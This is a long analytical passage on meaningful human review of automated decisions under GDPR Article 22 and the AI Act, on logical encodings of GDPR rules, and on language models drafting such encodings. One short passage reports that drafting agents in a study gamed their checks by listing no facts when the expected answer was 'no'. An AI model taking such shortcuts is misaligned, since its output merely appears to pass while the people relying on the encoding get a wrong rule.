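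The Dutch text also distinguishes formal authority from authority that people feel able to use. In one example, a manager can see that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to correct the system. In Poland, a handbook told staff at public employment offices that the system recorded every change they made. The staff rarely went against the algorithm, because they feared punishment for errors. The Dutch authority says there is no ideal number of minutes for a review, since the time a reviewer needs depends on the decision.

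Neither text is binding law. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) presents the UK guidance as a draft for consultation, and the final version was due later in 2026, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, a law firm's briefing. The Dutch authority published its final version on 23 July 2025. That version keeps the four headings, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), limits the document to human involvement before a decision. The consultation text said its criteria were also relevant to reviews requested by the data subject, although the authority had not written them for that purpose.

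Evidence for each criterion can come from the design of the system, from records, or from the reviewer's reasoning:

| Criterion | Design | Records | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | The reviewer's screen lets them approve the loan | Past reversals | Whether the reviewer feels free to reverse |
| Competence | The screen explains the score | Training and test results | Whether the reviewer understands this score |
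| Access to information | The screen shows the payslip | Whether the reviewer opened it | Whether the reviewer understood it |
| Time | The queue sets no hourly target | Minutes spent on the file | Whether the reviewer stopped too early |
| Actual consideration | Nothing | Written reasons | Whether the payslip affected the judgement |

Formal authority and access to information depend mainly on design, so an inspector could check them before the lender refuses anyone. Competence and time can be checked from records. Actual consideration happens in E7's head, so written reasons are only indirect evidence of it.

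### Could the reviewer have changed the result?

A natural way to formalise authority is with a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Let *Result(r, x)* be the final result for refusal *r* if the reviewer does *x*:

```
CanChange(r)  ↔  Result(r, confirm) ≠ Result(r, reverse)
```

A developer could test this on a copy of the lender's software by entering both answers and comparing the results. The manager who cannot correct the alert fails the test. A reviewer also fails if a supervisor always undoes their reversals, provided that the model includes the supervisor.

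A reviewer who confirms every refusal still satisfies *CanChange(r)*. If E7 had chosen to reverse Ana's refusal, she would have got the loan. That is true even if E7 has never reversed a decision. The formula would still be true if the lender replaced E7 with a script that always clicks "confirm", because it describes what the buttons do.

To exclude such a reviewer, an encoder can vary the facts of the case instead of the reviewer's answer:

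```
Responsive(h, r)  ↔  Judgement(h, r with a payslip showing enough income)
                       ≠ Judgement(h, r with a payslip showing too little)
```

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) mentions a related philosophical framework for "meaningful human control", which requires control to respond to reasons. A reviewer who confirms every decision does not meet this requirement. Neither does one who reverses every refusal that comes with an attachment, such as a payslip, because the attachment's content makes no difference to them.

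This definition is closer to what regulators mean by considering a case, but it is much harder to check. Software gives the same answer each time it runs on the same input, but E7 would remember Ana's file the second time. The lender could instead give E7 a similar file with a different payslip. The result would be evidence of how E7 usually works, but E7 might have been less careful on 2 April.

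### Part of the decision, or a correction to it

Baum and Laux classify people by their causal role in the process. Someone is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and "on the loop" if it produces decisions by default but they can prevent, change or override one. They compare the first role to a gate, as in a system that waits for approval, and the second to a switch, as in a system that goes ahead unless someone objects within ten minutes. A well-known scale of automation places these two arrangements on neighbouring levels, as if they differed only in degree.

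```
Gate(h, P)    ↔  every run of P that produces a decision includes an act by h
Switch(h, P)  ↔  by default, P produces a decision without h,
                 but in some run h prevents, changes or overrides it
```

Ana's lender refused her without involving an employee, and E7 could override the refusal later, so E7 was a switch. But if *P* is the review, E7 is a gate, because no confirmation can go out until E7 records a result. Baum and Laux accept that the classification depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. An encoder therefore has to name the process, or two correct models will classify the same employee differently.

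The timing of Ana's review is harder to fit into their scheme. They distinguish people who can step in before a decision takes effect, people who check past decisions and adjust the system for the future, and people who set its limits in advance. A review under Article 22(3) reopens a decision about one person after it has taken effect, so it doesn't exactly match any of these roles.

A person's causal role also doesn't determine how well they perform it. An employee who must click "approve" before anything happens is a gate, even if they give the decision little thought. Baum and Laux make this point and conclude that a well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better than a careless one at a gate. They also argue that the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight is stronger than Article 22, whose wording requires only that a human was present. That may be true of the wording,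 but regulators already apply a stricter test.

Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system. A judge may weigh a risk score alongside separate legal reasoning. But a hospital doctor who has worked with an early-warning system for years may have learned from it how to recognise danger, and will tend to miss the same things it does. E7 could be in the same position after reading thousands of the lender's scores. Such a reviewer might study Ana's file for half an hour and still repeat the system's mistake.

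### The reviewer as an oracle

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, the study of what algorithms can compute. An oracle machine is an algorithm that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their version, the source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers send the machine down different paths and those paths do not all have the same possible outputs.

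They use the number of real queries to distinguish three arrangements, which might look like this at the lender:

| Arrangement | Real queries | What E7 can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Let the refusal stand, or halt the process without a result |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Choose between refusal and approval |
| Involved interaction | Several, perhaps without limit | Correct Ana's income, run the score again, ask her about a debt, then decide |

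If E7 could only halt the case, the result would change from "refused" to "no decision", and the counterfactual formula *CanChange* would be true even though Ana would still have no loan. Chiodo and colleagues correct this weakness by not counting halting as an output, so in their model a reviewer who can only halt the process has no real influence on it.

They recommend involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing and lets the person add information. However, this makes responsibility harder to assign. If E7 and the software exchange ten answers and the refusal is wrong, it may be impossible to tell whether E7 or the software caused the error.

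But the number of questions can be misleading. Twenty yes-or-no questions give a person the same choice as a single list of 1,048,576 options, although nobody could use the list. A machine could also ask many questions and ignore or invert the answers. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that real systems are difficult to classify, because this requires showing that no simpler arrangement would produce the same results, which examples alone cannot do.

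A reviewer who confirms everything also passes this test, because a query is real if different answers *would* lead to different outputs, and a person who always gives the same answer is still an oracle. Chiodo and colleagues deal with this separately, in a list of ways human review fails, which they apply to the SCHUFA case. The bank made the final decision on each loan, but in their reading, automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much) had reduced an endpoint action to trivial monitoring.

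A person can also have the power to intervene but be warned too late to use it. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, the first recorded death of this kind. The employee at the wheel could brake or steer at any time. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but didn't warn the employee until 0.2 seconds before, which is roughly human reaction time. The employee had also been looking down at the control panel, so, as Chiodo and colleagues point out, the machine, the procedure and the person all failed at once. A formula stating only that the employee could intervene would have been true throughout the journey.

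### The same word at both ends of the right

UK law defines a decision as solely automated if nobody had a meaningful part in taking it, and EU regulators read Article 22 in much the same way. If a review must also be meaningful, the same predicate appears twice:

```
Solely(d)    ↔  ¬∃h Meaningful(h, d)
Reviewed(d)  ↔   ∃h Meaningful(h, review of d)
```

If 40 seconds with the file was not a meaningful review, the lender still owes Ana one. The confirmation of 2 April may also be a new solely automated decision, since no person had a meaningful part in it. Ana could then ask for a review of the confirmation, receive another review of 40 seconds, and ask again.

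If 40 seconds was enough for a meaningful review, the lender has done its duty. But the lender could then have an employee spend 40 seconds on each application before refusing it, and Article 22 would not apply to those refusals. A low standard therefore benefits the lender in two ways, because fewer people have the right to human intervention and the right costs less to satisfy.

The formulas are consistent, but defining "meaningful" from the law alone is circular. A decision is solely automated if human involvement was not meaningful, and involvement is meaningful if it stops the decision from being solely automated. A program cannot resolve this by calculation, so it needs either a separate definition, such as the regulators' criteria, or a person's finding on whether the involvement was meaningful.

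An encoder could also use two predicates, because reviewing a decision is a different task from taking part in the original one. When E7 opened the file, it contained a payslip and Ana's request, neither of which the lender had on 1 March. A meaningful review should at least deal with what she sent, which an employee reading her original application could not have done. The ICO's draft likewise discusses human intervention in a section on safeguards, separate from the definition of a solely automated decision.

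Organisations often misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it (Keystone Law, 2026). An employer who wrongly believes that a person is involved has no reason to offer rejected applicants a review.

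Other controllers may be unable to prove that human involvement was meaningful. In a published response to the Dutch authority, the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) lists the authority's concerns about software that selects people for checks. One is that meaningful human involvement did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet show that it did. A program that puts the burden of proof on the controller would treat those two situations alike.

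### How people treat a machine's advice

The legal standard assumes that a person with enough power, training and time will use them. Research on automated advice gives reasons to doubt this. Baum and Laux cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen, which found that algorithmic risk assessments can change people's decisions, sometimes making them worse or less fair, even when those people have the final say. *Meaningful Human Intervention* cites later work by Green and Chen in which people were more likely to judge something a risk if they saw a risk score. It also warns of the opposite tendency, where reviewers distrust algorithms and reject good advice.

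More recent evidence concerns the choices a system leaves to its reviewer. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second videos in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and then had up to seven seconds to pick an action from a list of six or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six actions, four, two or only one.

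In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one failure. Participants with a single option felt less morally responsible for a crash than those in the other groups. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. How responsible people felt did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six options. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

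For the lender, this suggests that a screen on which E7 can only click "confirm" would weaken E7's sense of responsibility, while adding one genuine alternative might restore much of it. The experiment cannot show whether E7 would catch mistakes. The simulated AI never removed the correct action in the first nine videos, and no choice could prevent the crash in the tenth, so participants never had a chance to correct a wrong recommendation. They were also not experts, and no real drone was at risk. Participants with one option made the most accurate decisions only because the AI had already chosen for them.

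A rougher figure comes from a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), where the speaker's slide put acceptance of incorrect answers at 80% among people who had asked an AI assistant for advice. Asking for advice differs from checking a finished decision, and a trained credit officer may do better. To find out, a lender would have to give its own reviewers wrong refusals and count how many they reverse.

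### Checklists and experiments under the AI Act

The AI Act raises the same problem on a larger scale. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it.

These duties do not yet apply to Ana's lender. Article 14 was due to apply to credit assessment systems from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed this to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date.

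Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check compliance with such duties. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has had suitable training and been told about automation bias. This takes little effort, and a program could do much of it from records. But an overseer who has taken a course on automation bias can still accept every recommendation the system makes.

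The alternative is to test the overseers by having them monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. Such a study measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs specialists to run it, and its results may not hold in another office or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when the checklist is inconclusive.

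Both methods need a standard, and the standards bodies were still writing theirs in 2025. Langer and colleagues warn that until there is one, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify whatever it had done as the best possible option. Unlike a checklist item, which is either true or false, an experiment produces an estimate, such as "reviewers caught 60% of errors", and somebody has to decide whether 60% is enough. For some errors, people do not even agree on the right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy simultaneously.

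One part of Article 14 is easier to check. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A monitor can require entries from two different accounts, but it cannot detect whether the second person looked at the face or at the first person's answer.

### A thousand reviews and two reversals

A lender can estimate how well its reviews work without knowing what its reviewers were thinking. Suppose Ana's lender reviewed 1,000 refusals in the past year and reversed two, though a separate audit found that 8% of its refusals were wrong. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, recommends this kind of testing, with a documented sampling method and limits on acceptable error.

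If 8% of the reviewed refusals were wrong, there were about 80 errors among them. The following table assumes that reviewers never reversed a correct refusal and that each case was independent of the others. It gives the probability of seeing no more than two reversals:

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Expected reversals | Probability of two or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | Practically zero |
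| One in 4 | 20 | About 1 in 2.6 million |
| One in 10 | 8 | About 1.3% |
| One in 40 | 2 | About 68% |

E7 and the other reviewers hardly ever correct the system. Reviewers who caught even a quarter of the errors would almost never produce so few reversals. A standard calculation gives an upper limit of about 8% of errors caught, with 95% confidence. If some of the reversals were mistakes, the reviewers caught even fewer errors.

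How to interpret the number of reversals depends on how many refusals were wrong. If only 0.2% of refusals had been wrong, perfect reviewers would have reversed two in 1,000. *Meaningful Human Intervention* therefore recommends using reversal counts only as a starting point for further investigation.

The 8% also depends on which refusals the audit covered. If the auditors sampled from all refusals, it may not hold for people who asked for a review. Applicants who know that the lender has their income wrong are probably more likely to ask, in which case the reviewers missed more than 80 errors. The audit also needs a definition of an error. The lender cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the auditors would probably have asked experienced staff to reassess each file under the lender's own lending rules, which could also be wrong.

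More reversals would not necessarily mean better reviews. Employees who reversed 80 refusals at random would produce the expected number but correct only six or seven errors. To check whether reviewers reverse the right refusals, the lender can mix prepared files with known mistakes into the normal queue and record which ones they catch, a method regulators call mystery shopping. If it also adds correct refusals, it can see whether reviewers overrule the system too often.

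The count does not show why the reviews fail. The employees may have too little time, their screens may not show the documents that would reveal a mistake, or they may be afraid to disagree with the system, like the staff in Poland. The ICO's toolkit recommends logging each override with the reasons for it. That log could discourage reversals if reviewers have to write a paragraph to reverse a refusal but need only one click to confirm it. The lender could avoid this by requiring reasons for both, and the toolkit also recommends recording the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions.

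### Why the count cannot settle Ana's case

In a simple model, a careful reviewer catches every error and an empty review confirms every refusal. Two reversals in 1,000 reviews would then suggest about 25 careful reviews, since 8% of 25 is two. The other 23 careful reviews would have confirmed correct refusals. The lender therefore sent out 998 confirmations, about 23 of them after a careful review, and the count does not show whether Ana's was one of those 23.

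The ICO's criteria apply to every decision about a person, so showing that most reviews are empty does not establish that this one was. On these figures alone, probably nobody properly considered her payslip, but the same figures would support that conclusion about each of the 23 careful reviews. A good test result would not settle the question either, because even if E7 had caught 45 of 50 planted errors, E7 could still have been distracted on 2 April.

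The count is more useful as evidence against the lender as a whole. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a procedure which misses nearly every error is not one of the "suitable measures" Article 22(3) requires. In Ana's own case, the same figures might lead a court to make the lender show what E7 did.

The 40 seconds are evidence about her review in particular. *Meaningful Human Intervention* suggests going through the process several times with reviewers to estimate how long a decision normally takes. If experienced employees need at least 90 seconds to open a payslip, compare the income with the application and reach a view, it is hard to believe that E7 did all this in 40. If some of them can do it in 30 seconds, E7 may have done so as well, but she may also have spent the time looking at the wrong page, so no length of time can prove that she considered the case properly.

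Better evidence would need a different procedure. The Dutch text describes cognitive forcing, in which reviewers sometimes make their own decision before they see the algorithm's. E7 could receive Ana's application and payslip without the score, and record a decision with reasons before seeing the system's decision. In an ordinary review, E7 would still know that the system had refused Ana, because only refused applicants ask for a review. The lender could hide this by mixing approved applications in with the refused ones. A decision made this way could still be careless, but E7 could not have copied it from the system.

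## From legal text to formulas: encoding by experts and by language models

Every check described so far depends on a formula that somebody wrote from a paragraph or two of the law. A whole regulation takes hundreds of formulas with a shared vocabulary, and few people know both the law and the logic well enough to judge the result. The most comprehensive attempt to encode the GDPR is DAPRECO, whose formulas Hublet and colleagues later converted into temporal logic. Language models can now draft such formulas much faster than experts can, but somebody still has to check whether they match the law.

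### Norms as pairs

In *Formalizing GDPR provisions in reified I/O logic*, Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues explain how they built DAPRECO. They used input/output logic, which treats a norm as a pair (*a*, *b*) that returns the consequence *b* given the condition *a*. This avoids calling norms true or false. A lender can obey or break the norm "the lender must review the refusal", but the norm isn't true or false in the way that the statement "the lender reviewed the refusal" is.

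DAPRECO sorts its pairs into three sets. The last column shows how each kind of rule could apply to Ana.

| Set | Reading of (*a*, *b*) | Number of rules | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations | Given *a*, *b* is obligatory | 271 | Given a valid request, a review is obligatory |
| Permissions | Given *a*, *b* is permitted | 76 | Given the contract exception, automation is permitted |
| Constitutive rules | *a* counts as *b* | 619 | A score with a determining role counts as a decision |

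The program first applies the constitutive rules to the facts, then applies the other two sets of rules to the results and the original facts. If the output contains a duty to review Ana's refusal and the facts include a statement that nobody reviewed it, the program reports a violation.

The logic leaves out some familiar inferences. Suppose the law punishes both killing a dog and robbing a bank with two years in prison, and John did one of the two but nobody can tell which. Ordinary logic implies that John must spend two years in prison. Robaldo and colleagues drop this inference because, they argue, a court would need evidence of a specific offence.

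That caution suits criminal law, but it could hurt Ana. Suppose the lender's file shows that it relied on either the contract exception or the consent exception, but not which one. Separate rules for contract and consent would produce no duty to review, while a single rule covering "contract or consent" would produce one. Most lawyers would regard the two versions as the same law, and the encoder might have split the rule only to keep things tidy.

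Another restriction concerns chains of duties. Suppose the lender ought to review the refusal and, if it does, ought to send Ana the result. Some versions of input/output logic derive a separate duty to send the result, even if no review takes place. DAPRECO's version derives only a combined duty to review the refusal and send the result.

### Naming events

DAPRECO also uses reification, which treats an event or a state as a thing that a formula can refer to. In an ordinary formula, *Review(E7, r)* means that E7 reviewed the refusal. In a reified one, *Review′(e, E7, r)* only names that event *e*, and a separate predicate, *RexistAtTime(e, t)*, means that the event happens at time *t*. A formula can then describe a review that ought to take place, or give it a deadline, without implying that it took place.

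A rule can refer to another duty in the same way. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has published someone's data and is obliged to erase them must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers. The duty to inform therefore depends on the duty to erase. To allow such references, DAPRECO pairs each obligation and permission with a constitutive rule stating that somebody has it. If each is paired with exactly one such rule, these pairings account for 347 of the 619 constitutive rules.

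The formula for Article 7(1) shows how the pieces fit together. Under that article, a controller that processes data on the basis of consent must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. In words, DAPRECO's version is roughly:

```
IF    z is personal data about w
      y controls z and has nominated x as the processor
      ep:   x processes z
      ep rests on the purpose epu
      ehc:  w gives consent c
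      c authorises the purpose epu
      ep and ehc really exist at time t1
THEN  at t1, y must be able to demonstrate ehc
```

The label *ehc* names the event of giving consent, so the last line can require the controller to demonstrate that particular event.

The vocabulary differs from the law in several places. Hublet and colleagues point out that Article 7(1) concerns processing based on consent, while the formula bases the processing on a purpose, which the consent authorises. In the formula, the consent also doesn't identify the controller who received it. Because the conditions include a nominated processor, the formula doesn't cover a lender that handles its own data unless another rule counts the lender as its own processor.

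### The storage format and Article 22

DAPRECO stores its formulas in LegalRuleML, an XML format for legal rules. Each formula links to the paragraph it encodes, in a tagged copy of the GDPR, and to PrOnto, an ontology (a structured vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them). For example, PrOnto includes a property for whether an act of processing is lawful, and DAPRECO's rules supply the conditions under which it is. If the EU rewrites Article 22, an editor could follow the links to find every formula that needs review. Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini (2020), in *The DAPRECO knowledge base*, describe the collection as the largest freely available one in LegalRuleML.

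The project deliberately skipped Articles 51 to 76, which mostly concern the regulators. Article 22 lies outside that range, but Robaldo and colleagues also say that they have not yet covered every other article. They explain their method with formulas from Articles 5, 6, 8, 12, 17 and 33. An encoding of the right to human intervention in the same style might look like this original sketch:

```
IF    d is a solely automated decision about w with a significant effect
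      the contract exception covers d
      eq:  w asks the controller y for a review of d, at time t1
      no exception to this duty is known
THEN  it is obligatory that
      er:  a person acting for y reviews d, at some time t2 ≥ t1
      er is not delayed
```

The last line follows the DAPRECO formula for Article 33(2), under which a processor must report a data breach to the controller "without undue delay". The formula uses a predicate, *nonDelayed*, but doesn't define when it holds, so someone else must decide that.

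DAPRECO can also hold conflicting interpretations. Robaldo and colleagues illustrate this with three invented court decisions on whether unauthorised access to data counts as a data breach. An Italian court says yes, a Spanish court says no, and a French court says yes except during a security test. Each decision becomes a separate rule, and LegalRuleML marks the rules as alternatives that cannot all hold at once. Before the SCHUFA judgment, an encoder could have recorded the dispute over credit scores this way instead of choosing one interpretation.

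### Exceptions and missing facts

Article 8 of the GDPR contains a chain of exceptions. Consent normally makes processing lawful, but the consent of a child under 16 is not enough for an online service, and member states may lower that age to no less than 13. DAPRECO handles the chain with negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when the program cannot derive it, so the general rule applies unless the program can derive an exception. A second rule derives the exception if the person is younger than the minimum age, and further rules set that age for each country.

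This is compact and easy to extend, but if a company never asks its users how old they are, the program cannot derive that a user is under 16. The exception then fails and a child's consent counts as valid, so under these rules the company benefits from not asking.

The same could happen in the sketch for Article 22, whose fourth condition is that no exception is known. This would favour Ana, because a lender that wanted to rely on an exception would have to establish it. As with the two PYTHEN versions of the ban, how the encoder writes the rule determines who benefits when a fact is missing.

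### What the lawyers checked

The DAPRECO team asked lawyers to check formulas. *An Agile Approach to Validate a Formal Representation of the GDPR* (Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, 2019) addresses the problem that lawyers could not read them. In the XML, a reader had to look in another part of the file just to see whether a rule was an obligation or a permission. The researchers therefore wrote a program that turned each formula into structured English, then rewrote the output by hand as a table of premises, conclusion, legal concepts and overall meaning.

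Four legal evaluators, two of whom knew deontic logic, compared the formats for Article 5(1)(a) and Article 7(1). They almost unanimously found the handwritten table understandable. They disagreed about the automatic translation, and the two without training in logic could not understand the XML.

Four data protection lawyers then answered six questions about each article, covering whether the formula had the right kind of norm, included the important concepts and relations, and gave a correct, complete and concise interpretation. All four agreed that the norm was an obligation and that no important concept was missing. Most of their comments were about style. One found "obliged to be able to" odd, and others complained of redundancy. One thought that the formula had swapped the roles of controller and processor, which Bartolini and colleagues attributed to the amount of information in the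 table.

Hublet and colleagues later found an error in the formula for Article 7(1) that nobody had reported. The formula covered only consent given at the exact moment of processing. None of the six questions was about timing. The lawyers were also reading a table written by people who knew what the article was supposed to mean, and a phrase such as "the processing is based on consent" reads correctly whether the formula requires consent beforehand or at the same instant.

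English versions of formulas can contain mistakes of their own. In the formula for Article 12(7), which lets controllers add icons to the information they give people, *y* is the controller, but the published explanation calls *y* a processor. A lawyer who checked only the English would have looked for the mistake in the formula rather than in the explanation.

### Converting the rules into data checks

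For the bachelor's thesis *Facilitation of GDPR Compliance and Automation of Enforcement* at the Technical University of Munich, Frank (2023) wrote a program that converts DAPRECO into SHACL. SHACL is a web standard for checking whether data meets constraints such as "every customer record has a date of birth". A regulator could then use existing software to run the rules on a machine-readable description of what a company does with personal data. Frank suggests taking that description from the company's internal record of processing activities, which Article 30 requires, because a public privacy policy may leave out internal details.

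For the right to human intervention, a check like this could show whether a lender has declared a review procedure. Article 30 doesn't require the record to mention one, so the lender would have to add it. The check would not cover individual reviews such as Ana's unless somebody also supplied the log.

The conversion exposed flaws that human readers can easily overlook. Frank had to deal with vocabularies that DAPRECO never defined and predicates that it used inconsistently. For example, Robaldo and colleagues define *Obliged* with the time before the person, but their published formula for Article 17(2) puts the person first and the time last. A program that matches arguments by position would find a controller where the time should be.

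Hublet and colleagues also had to reconstruct the meaning of some notation in their own conversion. Parts of it, especially reification, had no formal semantics, so they relied on descriptions in earlier papers. Converting a rule is a useful test because it forces somebody to settle what the rule means. But even a perfect converter will carry over every legal mistake in the original.

### Language models as encoders

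Experts spent years on DAPRECO and still left errors in it, so there is an obvious case for having software do the drafting. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) use five AI agents, each a language model with its own role. For a given article, one agent writes a realistic case that ends in a yes-or-no question, encodes the rule in PYTHEN's format of conditions and exceptions, and lists the relevant facts. An ordinary program then applies the rule to the facts. The other four agents score the case, the format, the logic and the legal accuracy from 0 to 100. The drafting agent revises its work until the average score passes 70.

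The average score is a weak filter here because a sample with perfect marks for the case, the format and the logic would pass with an average of 75 even if it scored zero on the law.

Six people with experience in AI and legal reasoning picked out 120 of the 400 samples that had passed, choosing ones that seemed clear. They sorted these into good and bad, and a legal expert reviewed the result. Nguyen and colleagues do not report which models they used or how many of the 120 were good, so the study gives no error rate. Any such rate would have covered only samples chosen for their clarity. Each annotator saw different samples, so nobody measured how often they agreed.

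In the study, the agents did well on provisions with definite conditions, such as Article 20, which lets people take their data to another service. In one case, a fitness app offered a customer only screenshots and PDF summaries. The rule listed the conditions for the right and a single exception, and the program correctly answered that the customer had the right whatever the company had sent. The agents did worse with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties that somebody breaks by doing nothing.

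Several of the errors could easily recur in an encoding of Article 22:

| What the agents did | Why it was wrong | A similar error for Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Let an employer use workers' detailed health data because a medical provider could lawfully process them | The exception belonged to the provider and its medical purpose | Letting a credit agency rely on a bank's contract exception without asking whether it can |
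| Made an identity check a condition of having the right to one's data | The check affects when the company may hand over the data | Treating Ana as having no right to a review until the lender confirms who she is |
| Required proof that each of eight exceptions did not apply | Whoever relies on an exception should have to establish it | Making Ana prove that no national law authorised the refusal |
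| Described a website's old, lawful consent form when the question concerned a planned change | The facts did not match the question | Entering the lender's written procedure instead of what E7 did |

All of these rules ran without error, and some gave the right answer. The rule for the website case correctly returned "unlawful", although the listed facts described a lawful form. Nguyen and colleagues also found agents taking shortcuts. When the expected answer was "no", the agent responsible for the facts sometimes listed none, so that the rule could not produce a "yes".

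In their 2025 work on defeasible deontic logic, Horner and colleagues split an Australian telecoms code into short passages, had language models extract rules from each, and compared the results with rules that experts had written. The models' rules came promisingly close to the experts'. But the comparison measures only agreement with experts, and experts can agree on a wrong formula, as those who encoded Article 7(1) in DAPRECO did.

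### Chains of exceptions

Article 22 nests its exceptions. It forbids automated decisions unless the contract exception applies, but that exception does not cover decisions that use health data unless the person has explicitly consented to that use. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether language models can apply rules of this shape. They had an interest in the result because their company, Aethis, sells an alternative in which models write the rules and a conventional solver applies them.

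Researchers wrote 225 scenarios about two British immigration requirements, an invented law on certifying spacecraft, and an invented construction insurance policy. In March 2026 the model Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly. In the other seven, it denied applicants something they were entitled to. The researchers ran those seven scenarios ten more times each and got no correct answers in 70 attempts, so the errors were not random. A longer prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately cut the wrongful refusals from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

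By April, most of the failures had disappeared. The error rate on the spacecraft scenarios had fallen from about 10% to 1.5%, or one scenario in 68. GPT-5.4's score on the insurance scenarios had risen from 96.6% to 100%, under the same model name and with the same prompt. Developers have released stronger models since, so the March scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Simpson and colleagues conclude that an organisation that tested a model in March would have been running a system that behaved differently in April, without any notice. This is a problem for a lender that has to justify a decision months later, even if the change was an improvement.

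Their own engine got all 225 scenarios right, but the answer key came from the same formal rules that the engine applied, so the score shows only that the engine follows its rules. A better test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks that other researchers had built. The engine beat three leading models on that test, by as much as 41 percentage points in some tasks.

The study tested models that apply rules, while Nguyen and colleagues tested models that write them. A model that misapplies Article 22 to Ana gives one person a wrong answer, but if a model writes the rule wrongly, a solver that applies it perfectly will give everyone in Ana's position the same wrong answer. But somebody can inspect a written rule before anyone relies on it. That is the main advantage of the Aethis design, provided that the inspection catches errors.

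### Why a correct proof is not enough

A program can check that a formula obeys the grammar, that its arguments have the right types, and that it doesn't contradict the other formulas. DAPRECO's rule for Article 7(1) could pass all such tests and still miss consent given the day before, because the tests don't compare the formula with the legal text.

Hublet and colleagues' improved version of the rule still contains an error. It applies only if the person gave consent at some earlier point, so it requires nothing of a company that claims a consent nobody ever gave. But doubtful consent is exactly the case in which Article 7(1) ought to make the company produce evidence. The company should still be in breach of another rule, on the lawfulness of processing. Replacing "the person gave consent" with "the company relies on consent" would fix the error.

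The improved version also contains a variable error. Hublet and colleagues wanted the consent to identify the controller, but the variable they added stands for the processor elsewhere in the formula. Their software still confirmed that a program could enforce the rule. For future work, they recommend that a technical expert and a legal expert draft the vocabulary and rules together, as in pair programming.

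Mathematicians face much less of this difficulty. If AI agents write a computer-checked proof of a well-known theorem, nobody has to read it to trust it, even if it would fill thousands of pages, because the proof checker verifies every step. People only have to confirm that the definitions and the final statement are the intended ones, and mathematicians usually agree on what a well-known theorem says.

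In an encoding of the GDPR, the statement is much longer than the proof. The derivation that gives Ana a review takes a handful of steps, which any solver can check. Almost everything that could be wrong is in the statement, which in DAPRECO's case consists of 966 formulas that somebody has to compare with the law. In court, the parties often disagree about the statement. Ana and the lender would accept the same derivation from "the automated decision was necessary for the contract" to "the lender owes a review". They would argue about whether the decision was necessary, and an AI agent could produce valid proofs for both sides.

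Stronger models will probably make fewer of the slips that Nguyen and colleagues found, just as the failures on exception chains decreased within a month. They can also list the possible readings of an ambiguous paragraph. But better drafting cannot settle a disputed reading before a court has ruled.

### Ways to check faithfulness

Where lawyers agree on the law, people can test an encoding by checking whether the program reproduces the result a lawyer expects from a given set of facts. One case with consent on Monday and processing on Tuesday would have exposed the error in DAPRECO's Article 7(1). The lawyer should write the cases without seeing the formulas. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, the same agent invented the case, the rule and the facts, so a misunderstanding of the article could affect all three.

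Back-translation turns a formula into ordinary language so that a lawyer can compare it with the original legal text. DAPRECO's validation used this method and shows its main danger, which is that the translator supplies a sensible meaning the formula lacks. A language model might do this even more readily, since it can complete the sentence from a predicate name such as *GiveConsent*. One precaution would be to replace the predicate names with neutral labels before translating and restore them afterwards.

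In independent double encoding, two people or teams translate the same text separately, and a solver searches for facts on which their versions disagree. If one encoder treats an available review as a condition of the contract exception and the other treats it as a separate duty, the solver will return the case of a lender that relies on the exception but offers no reviews. Lawyers can then consider that case instead of comparing two sets of formulas. If they disagree too, the encoders can keep both versions and report both results.

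The second encoder has to be independent of the first. Four checking agents, each with different instructions, missed the error about the employer's access to health data. Two language models trained on similar texts may misread a provision in the same way, and so may two lawyers who learned from the same textbook.

These methods would catch different errors:

| Error | Test case that would reveal it | Back-translation | Second encoding |
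|---|---|---|---|
| Consent counts only at the moment of processing | Consent on Monday, processing on Tuesday | Only if the translation states the times | Likely, if the other team models time properly |
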